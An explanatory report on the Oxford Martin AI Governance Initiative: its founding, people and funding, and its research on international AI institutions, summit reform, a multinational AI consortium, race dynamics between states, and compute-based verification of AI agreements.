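# The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative: its research on frontier AI and international agreements

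## How the initiative began, who runs it and who pays for it

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI) is a research group at the University of Oxford. Its members study how governments could manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, individually and jointly, and which technical tools they would need. About sixty people are connected with it, most of whom work or are doing a doctorate elsewhere.

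A few terms recur in its work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, with abilities that could endanger public safety. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks; Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute.

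### A programme of the Oxford Martin School

The Oxford Martin School, a part of the University of Oxford that funds research across disciplines, announced the initiative on 4 September 2023 in *New programmes to focus on challenges of Net Zero*. It announced two other programmes at the same time, one on recovering critical metals from volcanic plumes and one on the rules that countries need to meet the Paris climate goals. The School gave the initiative the task of anticipating the risks of AI and helping decision-makers develop national and international regulation.

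The School has no fixed subject, which explains the odd grouping. In *Ideas into action* it described itself as a "kickstarter" for experimental research since 2005, and many of its early programmes have grown into institutes with their own funding. Oxford academics compete for its money in open calls. In the call nearest in date to AIGI's founding, *Research funding* (2023), the School asked for two-page proposals that ordinary research councils would be unlikely to support. A committee judged them on the scale of the problem, the quality of the research, the likely effect outside academia, and the reasons why the School in particular should pay. The School offered up to £1 million for programmes, which had typically run one to five years, and applicants had to explain how the work would continue after the money ran out. By the 2026 round, described in *Opportunities for research funding*,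 applicants also had to come from at least two departments. In one recent round the School picked four programmes from more than 60 ideas.

AIGI's first job advertisements appeared within weeks of the announcement. In *Programme Manager, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative*, the School said the early research would address what form regulation of frontier AI should take, which methods from machine learning, chip design and cryptography could help states check compliance with a treaty, and who should decide which auditors get access to a model. As one would expect under the School's model, the manager and two postdoctoral researchers were offered three-year contracts, and the manager's duties included finding new funders.

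### The co-directors

Robert Trager, a political scientist, came to Oxford from a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles. He is International Governance Lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a separate research organisation, which lists arms control, nonproliferation and the construction of international orders among his subjects. His OECD profile, *Robert Trager*, also lists diplomatic practice and the design of institutions. This background shows in much of the initiative's research, which treats AI the way earlier scholars treated dangerous weapons. It studies the problem of getting rival states to accept limits and to believe that the others are keeping them.

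Maike Osborne, the other co-director, is a professor of machine learning. (Papers and pages from before 2026 often carry the name Michael Osborne.) Osborne's best-known work is "The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper written with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, which assessed how easily computers could take over 702 occupations in the United States. With help from machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier on those labels, using official data on how far each occupation depends on dexterity, creativity and social skill, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70%, which they classed as high risk, accounted for 47% of US employment.

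The figure became famous, and people easily misread it. The School points out in *Preparing societies for the future of work* that Frey and Osborne estimated what technology could do, not how many jobs would disappear or when. The main objection to their estimate is that the occupation is the wrong unit. Two people with the same job title may do quite different tasks, and a machine that takes over some of those tasks can leave both in work. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the estimate for the OECD using survey data on individual workers' tasks, and their figure for the United States was 9%.

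Frey and Osborne revisited their original study ten years later. The Oxford Martin School reported their view that generative AI had further widened the scope of automation, but would also make many jobs easier for people with lower skills. This is a change of emphasis, since making a job easier can increase competition for it rather than eliminate it.

President Obama's economic advisers combined the estimates behind Frey and Osborne's 47% figure with wage data and found that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour faced pressure from automation, against 4% of those paying over $40. The White House used the result in a 2016 report. Staff at the Bank of England and the World Bank applied the approach to other economies.

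### A small staff and a long list of affiliates

In April 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative listed about sixty people on its website, but only about ten had titles that suggest a staff post. Fazl Barez, a machine-learning researcher, leads the technical work. Marta Ziosi leads a group on best practices, which covers risk management and technical standards, and Nicholas Caputo is a legal researcher. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has recently written about the economics of ever larger AI models, is a senior researcher. The staff has been growing. In 2026 the University of Oxford advertised several posts, including a *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Risk* (2026) and a *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI & Geopolitics* (2026).

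Nearly everyone else on the list is an affiliate, a visiting fellow or an adviser. The initiative doesn't define "affiliate" there, but in practice affiliates take part in its research while working or studying at another institution. Ben Harack, who led its report on verifying international agreements, is a "DPhil affiliate" (DPhil is Oxford's name for a doctorate). The *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* (2025) introduced others, who work at the research organisation RAND, the University of Toronto and a consultancy. The visiting fellows include Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who works on international policy at Anthropic. Both companies build the systems that the initiative wants governments to oversee, so these ties give it useful access to knowledge but make it harder to keep its distance from the companies.

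Affiliates also broaden the range of subjects. Andrew Sutton, a former banker, leads work on finance, which was planned to include investor roundtables and a report on how investors can manage AI's risks and opportunities. Matthew Sharp led "Agentic Inequality", a paper on how differences in people's access to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), and in the quality of those agents, could create gaps in power and opportunity.

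All this makes it hard to say which papers are "AIGI work". The initiative published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, but only about a third of the paper's 29 authors appear on the initiative's own list of people. In 2025 the initiative presented a survey of experts on thresholds as the work of "our researchers". Thresholds are the levels of capability or risk at which an AI system should trigger extra oversight. GovAI lists the same survey among its own publications in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and one of GovAI's staff led it, with Trager as a co-author. Both groups can fairly claim the survey, but anyone who counts each group's output separately will count some papers twice. The label "AIGI" is a better guide to who took part in a paper than to who had the idea or paid for it.

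### The money

The largest grant on the public record came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, dates the award to March 2025 in *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The grant provides £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years to create a programme in technical AI governance, meaning technical analysis and tools that help people make, apply and enforce rules on AI. It supports postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty.

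The grant averages a little over £1 million a year, more than the School's 2023 call offered for an entire programme. If AIGI started on similar terms, outside philanthropy has long since replaced the School as its main source of funding. The School would count that as success, and it believes the programmes it backed in its first 15 years attracted over £100 million from other sources.

Much of the new money goes into training. In *Welcome to the AIGI Year-End Newsletter* (2024), the initiative said it expected to fund seven doctorates a year, and seven students joined in autumn 2025. The initiative runs the *Technical AI Governance Programme* with Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. For one early studentship, Osborne and an AIGI policy specialist were to supervise work on problems such as checking how a developer trained a model or letting outsiders audit it without exposing private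 data. The studentship was offered jointly with an Oxford doctoral centre named after Britain's public funder of engineering research. In their advertisement, *Fully Funded 4-year Doctoral Studentship*, the partners promised to pay fees and a living allowance but did not explain how they would split the cost.

A second donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the fund recommended $311,000 for AIGI as general support, which isn't tied to a single programme. The fund warned that it might not finalise every recommendation, so the announcement doesn't confirm that AIGI received the money.

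The School gave no budget when it announced the initiative, and the School's own contribution does not appear to be public. There is also no published figure for AIGI's total annual spending. In late 2026 the School advertised two posts under *Vacancies* for a "grant-funded research project" on verification in AI data centres, without naming the funder. Readers of the results will want to know who paid for the project, because verification is one of the initiative's main subjects.

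### GovAI and the Future of Humanity Institute

AIGI and GovAI are easy to confuse, and their people overlap a good deal. Trager holds a post at each, and Ord sits on GovAI's board. In April 2026, AIGI listed Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's executive director, as a postdoctoral researcher. When Oxford advertised AIGI's first research posts in 2023, it gave Trager's GovAI email for enquiries.

AIGI and GovAI are legally and financially separate. AIGI is part of the university, and its donors give their money to the university. GovAI has its own board and its own audit, and it described 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation. It moved its UK office from Oxford to London in April 2025. GovAI is much bigger than AIGI, with 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 and expenses of $11.9 million for the year.

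GovAI and AIGI are both linked to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity and closed in 2024. The School founded the institute with the philosophy faculty in 2005, according to a history on LittleSis, a database of ties between organisations. GovAI was once part of the institute, and a 2021 grant record preserved in Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI* lists the two names together. AIGI has a looser link, since it began under different directors before the institute closed, though Ord had worked at the institute for years.

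The funders overlap too. Open Philanthropy listed a February 2025 grant of $2,995,207 to GovAI close to the one for AIGI, and Tallinn's fund recommended money for both groups in the same round. Even if Tallinn's donation to AIGI arrived in full, Open Philanthropy accounts for about 95% of the identifiable philanthropic money. This is a concern even if everyone acts in good faith. When one funder supports two groups whose members sit on each other's lists and boards, agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups. Questions that don't interest the funder may go unstudied, and a change in the funder's strategy could hurt both groups at once.

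A donor has less influence over conclusions when it funds doctoral students, whom a university selects and examines, than when it commissions a report. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also tried to reduce groups' reliance on any one donor. In 2025 it began to offer part of its money as matching pledges, which pay out only when a group raises funds elsewhere, and it named a more diverse set of donors as a goal. Most of the $756,000 recommended for GovAI took that form, but none of the money recommended for AIGI did. The university setting probably protects the initiative's independence more than its funding arrangements do, though most of the known contracts there are temporary.

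### Claims of influence

In January 2026 the School described the initiative's achievements in *Governing AI for the public good*. It said AIGI's research informs policy discussions at the UN and in the EU, Britain and the United States, but did not link this claim to any particular law or official report. It also cited affiliates in senior roles at the EU AI Office and the UK institute, and a meeting in New Delhi that the Indian government designated an official lead-up event to its 2026 AI summit.

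The claim about people is easier to check because the initiative gives their names and roles. By the end of 2024, Claire Dennis, an affiliate, had joined the UK institute as strategy lead for the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment of AI's risks. Leonie Koessler, another affiliate, had gone on secondment to the European AI Office. Ziosi was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

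Trager is a member of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, and GovAI describes the thresholds survey as a collaboration with the OECD. In 2026, researchers from the Oxford Martin School told British MPs that the country cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems.

Posts and invitations like these are good evidence that officials value the initiative's people, but weaker evidence that officials adopted its ideas. It is also hard to say who deserves credit for the access, because Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was a vice-chair for the same EU code. A White House wage analysis used an estimate from "The Future of Employment", which is stronger evidence of influence. The School's January 2026 list contains no comparable case for AIGI, which was then little more than two years old.

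## Which international bodies should govern AI: certification, summits and a shared developer

In July 2023, shortly before the Oxford Martin School announced the initiative, Trager co-wrote two papers on how governments should control advanced AI. "Frontier AI Regulation", led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, proposed measures a single government could take: safety standards for frontier models, a duty on developers to register and report on their work, and ways to make them comply, possibly through licences. Later work, such as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), adopted the paper's definition of frontier AI.

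In the second paper, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues compared four bodies that states could set up together: a commission to build expert consensus on AI's risks and opportunities, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Three of the eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI.

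A month later, Trager, Harack and colleagues worked out a standard-setting body in detail in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their proposal applies worldwide the kind of licensing that a national regulator might use.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to carry out jurisdictional certification. It would check whether a country's AI rules, and its enforcement of them, meet a shared standard. It would not certify firms or models.

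The scheme starts when a group of states agrees on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues sketched standards under which each government would require a licence to develop a model with more than a set amount of computation (their example was 10²⁴ operations), to run a firm that trains on that scale, and to operate a data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Data centre operators would have to refuse unlicensed customers.

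IAIO auditors would then check that each country has the right law and that its government can reliably enforce it.

The certificate matters because members ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They may also stop exporting AI chips to those countries. Each member writes the bans into its own trade law and applies them at its own borders, while the IAIO itself imposes no penalties.

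Finally, members can make certification conditional on enforcing the bans. International agreements usually have a free-rider problem, because a state that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade and goodwill while every other state shares the benefit. Each state would therefore rather leave enforcement to others. Under the IAIO's condition, a state that keeps trading with an uncertified country risks losing its own certificate. Enforcement becomes the default, and states that want to avoid it have to get the rules changed. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that this stricter version would take more political will to launch. If a very large market left, the other members might also drop their bans one after another.

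Most of these mechanisms already exist in other industries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee aviation and publishes the results. It can't ground planes, but the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if that country falls short of ICAO standards. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) also audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from those that fail. Parts of the maritime system also require states to write enforcement into domestic law, which is the precedent for the IAIO's last condition. The idea of judging a state's results as well as its laws comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

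Trager and colleagues cited these bodies' records as grounds for optimism. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when the ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure proves much about the institutions. Better aircraft and navigation surely account for much of the fall in accidents, and a country can comply with the FATF while criminals go on laundering money there. Trager and colleagues noted that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

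Suppose an invented country, Arvenia, is certified and has one successful AI company and a large car industry. To attract foreign investors, it stops inspecting its data centres. It keeps its licensing law, but IAIO auditors find that nobody enforces it and withdraw the certificate. Other members stop buying the AI company's services. They also stop buying Arvenian cars, because the carmakers use the company's model to design them. Chip deliveries to Arvenia stop too. Neighbouring Belmark would like to keep buying the cars, but it could lose its own certificate if it did. Arvenia's government now faces pressure from its carmakers as well as its AI company.

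To get back in, Arvenia could rebuild its inspectorate or ask the IAIO to monitor its firms directly, a service Trager and colleagues intended for countries that can't afford a capable regulator. Aviation offers a precedent for such help. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

### Objections to the scheme

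The biggest practical difficulty is that a customs officer can't tell from one of Arvenia's cars whether an engineer used an Arvenian model to design its brakes. Models are files that people can copy or use remotely, and they may not leave any mark on the finished product. Trager and colleagues conceded that software is harder to control than physical goods and wrote that export controls would have to keep evolving. They also pointed to techniques for marking the ownership of digital files, which might help to trace a copied model but would do little to show whether it was used to design a car. A workable IAIO would probably have to limit itself to chips and the sale of AI services, and it would then lose its leverage over the carmakers.

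World trade law is another obstacle, because it limits how far states can discriminate between each other's goods. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argued that the main trade treaties let states restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they don't discriminate arbitrarily. A ban might still have to pass a "necessity test" at the World Trade Organization. Adjudicators would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues thought bans that effectively reduced the risks would probably pass. But the tracing problem weakens the legal case, because a ban that customs officers can't apply accurately contributes little to safety.

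The scheme leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues limited it to civilian AI because private firms lead the field (in 2022, US firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion), while arms control is slow and often fails. They also expected that experience with civilian rules would help governments regulate military AI later. These are good reasons to start with civilian AI, but the limit excludes some of the most dangerous uses, and a government could move a project under military authority to avoid inspection.

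The IAIO also cannot produce the agreement on standards that it needs to begin. The permanent members of the UN Security Council all want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but their interests in AI diverge, and some might use inspections to learn about a rival's companies. Trager and colleagues would therefore have national regulators inspect the most advanced firms. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack argued that a few major players could start without consensus and let trade pressure bring in the rest. That depends on who the founders are, because a group without the United States, which controls most of the world's AI compute, would have much less to withhold from countries that stayed out.

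Two of the report's twelve authors, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, worked for Microsoft, which sells the kind of services that the IAIO's standards would cover. The report says that firms benefit from harmonised rules, and big companies can usually bear the cost of licensing more easily than small rivals can. A disclaimer says the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its authors' employers. More usefully, the report describes industry capture as a constant concern and recommends giving civil society seats on the IAIO's board. The conflict of interest remains, though the scheme would also require licences for Microsoft's own data centres, which a lobbyist for the company would be unlikely to propose.

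### What the summits produced

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to start the process at a global summit and agree on the regime's structure within six months. They pointed out that in 1944, 52 governments negotiated the ICAO's founding treaty in about a month.

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there signed a declaration on the safety of advanced AI and commissioned an international scientific report, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. The structure of the new regime should have been ready by the next summit, held in Seoul just over six months later, in May 2024. The main result of that summit was voluntary promises by leading companies to adopt safety frameworks.

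The series then moved further from the IAIO. In Paris in February 2025, the French hosts shifted the emphasis from safety to "action", which in practice meant adopting AI, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the meeting that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* The New Delhi summit of 2026 ended with another declaration, and governments have announced hosts through 2028. None of the four meetings is known for any step towards a certifying body.

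AIGI offered its own advice a week before the Paris summit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep the series focused on the most capable systems, which no other forum covered. They thought the summits' informality encouraged leaders to put effort into them, because leaders could shape a summit to their own priorities, but it also meant that each host more or less started again.

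Their main proposal was to split the summits into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of governments would negotiate about advanced AI, with the leading companies as members or observers. Possible members included China, which doesn't belong to the international network of AI safety institutes. In Track 2, a wider set of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. A small permanent staff would carry knowledge from one summit to the next, and officials would hold technical meetings in between. Past, present and future hosts would plan together, and countries would bid two years ahead to host a summit.

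The memo's six recommendations are far less ambitious than the IAIO. They concern who meets, how often and who sets the agenda, and none involves certificates or trade bans. About thirty authors, including Google DeepMind staff and scholars at Chinese institutions, were willing to put their names to these modest reforms, though according to the memo, authorship doesn't imply agreement with every recommendation.

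Even the modest version made little progress. In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues found in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* that the series still relied on informal structures, agendas driven by the host and an improvised secretariat. They repeated the call for two tracks and a more durable staff. The announcement of hosts through 2028 roughly matches the two years' notice that the original memo recommended, but governments may well have had their own reasons for it.

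The same month, the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Brookings Institution titled its account of the summits *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Such a divide matters more for the IAIO than any flaw in how the summits are organised, because shared minimum standards are harder to reach when the two leading AI powers are split.

### Which tasks and which countries

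If states can agree on only a few things, they need to know which are worth the effort. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024) offers a method for deciding and applies it to nine policy areas. It looks for four reasons to act internationally: harm may cross borders, companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest, some governments may lack the capacity to regulate alone, and incompatible national rules may hinder products and services that operate in many countries.

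They found strong benefits from international action on compute provider oversight, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and content provenance (records of where content came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction.

These results fit the IAIO's emphasis on data centres and testing. But Trager and colleagues also presented the IAIO as a remedy for algorithmic bias, and the case for international action on bias now looks weaker.

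Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) applied an idea from economics to the question in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A public good, such as clean air, is something that is hard to stop people from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Markets and governments tend to supply too little of such goods because everyone hopes someone else will pay. Safety work fits this description when its benefits spread across borders. If one country prevents an AI accident that would have harmed its neighbours, they benefit without having paid. Other safety work mostly protects the country or company that does it, so the case for sharing its cost is weaker.

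The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025), a US think tank, also published the report, and two of its sixteen authors, Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, worked there. Singer was also affiliated with AIGI. Carnegie and AIGI had already brought experts together to discuss how countries could jointly assess AI's risks. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noted that such assessments are harder for AI than for climate change, because AI's effects are more difficult to measure and more closely tied to national rivalries.

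AIGI's "Voice and Access in AI" (October 2024) examined the role of countries outside the leading group in both developing and governing AI. AIGI organised its pre-summit meeting in New Delhi in November 2025 with Carnegie India and the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank.

AIGI's institutional proposals give these countries a smaller role than such events might suggest. The 2025 summit memo listed India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among possible Track 1 members, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Velasco and colleagues reasoned that a smaller group gets more done, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in broader forums. The IAIO would reserve board seats for states without frontier AI and offer them cheap monitoring. It would also expose them to import and export bans they would have little power to resist.

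### Building frontier AI together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposed an international body that would build AI. Seven of the 29 authors gave AIGI as an affiliation, but Trager was not among them. The paper addressed what it called "bridge powers", countries that have substantial AI talent and infrastructure but are too small to stay at the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%.

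In their view, if such countries rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can cut them off, copy their data or impose worse terms. But if they avoid those systems, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. A partnership could offer an alternative because its members can share the cost of training a model, which is the same however many countries use it. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

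Abecassis and colleagues extended past growth rates and projected that between 2025 and 2028 the cost of the most expensive training run would rise from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion, and that of the leading cluster of chips from $3 billion to over $20 billion. These figures may be too low. In a note, they said Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, while their own projection was about $1.1 billion.

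They were more optimistic about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, they counted 87 who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count includes a French researcher who has spent twenty years in California, so it measures how many people the partnership could try to recruit, not how many would come.

Trager and Amro Awad, an Oxford engineer, took the idea to the British Parliament in July 2026. They estimated that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and run it through their own management software. Awad warned that if those companies or their governments restricted access, servers in the UK could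 become unusable.

The researchers recommended that Britain secure its own compute for critical national functions and join a consortium with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. A parliamentary committee published similar warnings about dependence the next day. The School noted how closely these warnings matched the Oxford research, but the briefing is unlikely to have influenced the committee's report much, since they came out only a day apart.

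In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users in allied countries lost access without warning until 1 July. Abecassis and colleagues had described this risk in general terms seven months earlier.

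A consortium is not necessarily the right response. *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (University of Surrey, 2026) summarises a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who start from the same episode and call home-grown British frontier AI an impossible task. They would rather run advanced models on local machines, negotiate guarantees of access between governments, and spend on basic cybersecurity, which they think buys more protection per pound than training a model. Their argument is mainly about Britain acting alone, and a consortium is meant to address that by pooling resources. But the partners would still have to agree on sites, each member's share and the handling of secrets, quickly enough to catch companies that are already ahead.

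Trager's own earlier work also raises a safety objection. In the 2023 certification report, Trager and colleagues warned that in military competition, states behind the frontier may have the strongest incentives to cut corners. Abecassis and colleagues expect a publicly run partnership to behave more responsibly than private labs. Perhaps it would, but a project that exists to catch up will face the same pressure to cut corners.

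The consortium would still depend on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged that in practice it would rely on American chips, and the US government, which cut off Anthropic's models, could also refuse to export the next generation of hardware. The consortium would gain some independence, because chips that members already own and keep in their data centres are harder to take away than a model that runs on someone else's servers. But it would need new chips every few years to stay near the frontier.

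## How rival states could check an AI agreement

Under any AI agreement between rival states, each must hold back in the belief that the others are doing so too. Verification is any process that lets states judge whether others are keeping an agreement. The IAIO would do this indirectly, by checking national regulators. States that distrust each other more deeply would want to check the computing itself, and AIGI's 2025 report on verification describes how they might do so.

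### Why a race makes states less careful

A government can fear an AI disaster and still neglect safety, because caution may let a rival develop the technology first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this problem mathematically.

In the model, two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research capability, x, drawn at random from the same range, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety reduces speed one for one, so a state's performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner uses the technology. With probability s this goes well, and otherwise a disaster hits both states equally. A state receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η is enmity, or how much a state loses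 when its rival wins.

State 1 wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is close to zero, the two states have nearly equal chances of winning, and neither gains much by skimping on safety. When m is very large, a state with even a slight lead is almost certain to win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared what happens when states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. Knowing neither is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own. Knowing both is safer than knowing only one's own, except when decisiveness is high. With high decisiveness and strong enmity, knowing both makes the race more dangerous. In the example they plotted, with enmity at 0.9, this switch happened at m = 6.

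Openness can make disaster more or less likely, depending on the capability gap it reveals between states. If the gap is large, the leader can be careful and the laggard has little reason to gamble. If it is small, both take fewer safety precautions. In the extreme case where any lead guarantees a win, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a gap of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.09 gives a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance.

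The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In the 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles but kept the real numbers secret, and the United States, believing it was behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. With Sputnik, by contrast, the Soviet Union showed its progress openly and the two countries were nearly level. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

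These cases show that the model can describe history, but they don't test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit its categories. The basic model also leaves out bargaining and third countries, and only the winner can cause a disaster in it. When the researchers changed the model so that the loser's carelessness mattered too, the race became more dangerous.

Later work supports some of this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that competitors develop AI less safely when they fall behind, and in the 2023 model, too, the weaker side takes less care. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race between firms. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. If the firms can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to quit.

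Rivals need some way to see whether the other side has stopped. But inspectors who also report how advanced a rival's models are could make a close race worse. A good check would show whether a state is keeping the rules while revealing as little as possible about its progress.

### Why the checks centre on chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues including Trager, argues that compute is much easier to govern.

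Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. By one estimate, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Very few firms make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

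Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building doesn't show what runs there. They also noted that better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, and that some specialised models need little to begin with.

They also noted that AI performance improves predictably with more compute. In the race model, this predictability suggests high decisiveness, which is when openness between close rivals is most dangerous. However, nobody has measured decisiveness for AI.

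Cloud companies could do some of the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, including Trager and Osborne, 2024) proposes that they secure models, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. Data the companies already hold can probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute it has used, but not what the model was trained on.

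### Which agreements states could verify

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, asked which AI agreements states could verify if conditions turned out badly. They made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't look only at the big ones.
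- Algorithms may improve fast, so a given number of chips may soon do much more.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail, so the checks must protect secrets.

They then rated five families of agreement, using two examples for the last.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
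|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules for data-centre computing | No | Yes |
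| Regulate | Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Transfers are politically limited because the sender has to accept the risk of misuse. Pooling scores well because states have long run joint institutions that let members see where their contributions go. Weapons score badly because they move around and armies won't show a rival how their weapons work.

The rating for data centres matters most because it covers the training and use of frontier models. That rating depends on combining four kinds of technique. States can watch each other unilaterally with satellites and spies, use security features built into AI chips, attach separate hardware elsewhere in the data centre, and rely on people such as inspectors and staff with inside knowledge.

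Harack and colleagues expected separate hardware to be ready sooner than new chip features. Those features need the cooperation of companies like Nvidia and Huawei, and the new chips then need several years to replace enough of the old ones. Rivals would also have to trust the new chips, but no one can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and manufacturers guard their methods too closely to let foreign inspectors watch. A separate device in the network can be much simpler. Two rival states could build it together in an older factory, perhaps after only several months of focused work.

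### One check, step by step

A treaty might ban training runs above a certain size from using a listed set of documents on making viruses more contagious. The state showing that it complies is called the Prover, and the state checking is called the Verifier. In a real treaty, most members would play both roles.

Before training starts, inspectors from both sides confirm which chips are in the Prover's data center and how they are connected, then install seals and sensors that would reveal tampering. They do the same at a neutral data center that both sides guard, probably in a third country.

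The Prover then trains its model at home. During training, its machines produce cryptographic commitments to the code, the training data and the finished model. A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, so its owner can later prove the data was not changed. The Verifier receives these strings but learns nothing about the model from them.

Later, the Prover sends the real code and data to the neutral centre in encrypted form. Machines there decrypt the files and check them against the commitments. If the Prover has removed the forbidden documents since the training run, the strings won't match.

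The Verifier supplies the test, which searches the training data for the listed documents and checks the size of the training run. Both sides have reviewed the program that carries out the test, but the Verifier may keep part of the test secret so that the Prover can't prepare for it. Only the result leaves the building, and the machines delete everything else.

Harack and colleagues described two ways to produce the commitments. One is confidential computing, which uses chip features that let parties run an agreed computation on private data and see only the result. The chips themselves produce evidence of which code and data they used. Nvidia's H100 already has such features, so this method could be used early, but many older chips lack them, and both states have to trust the company that made the chips.

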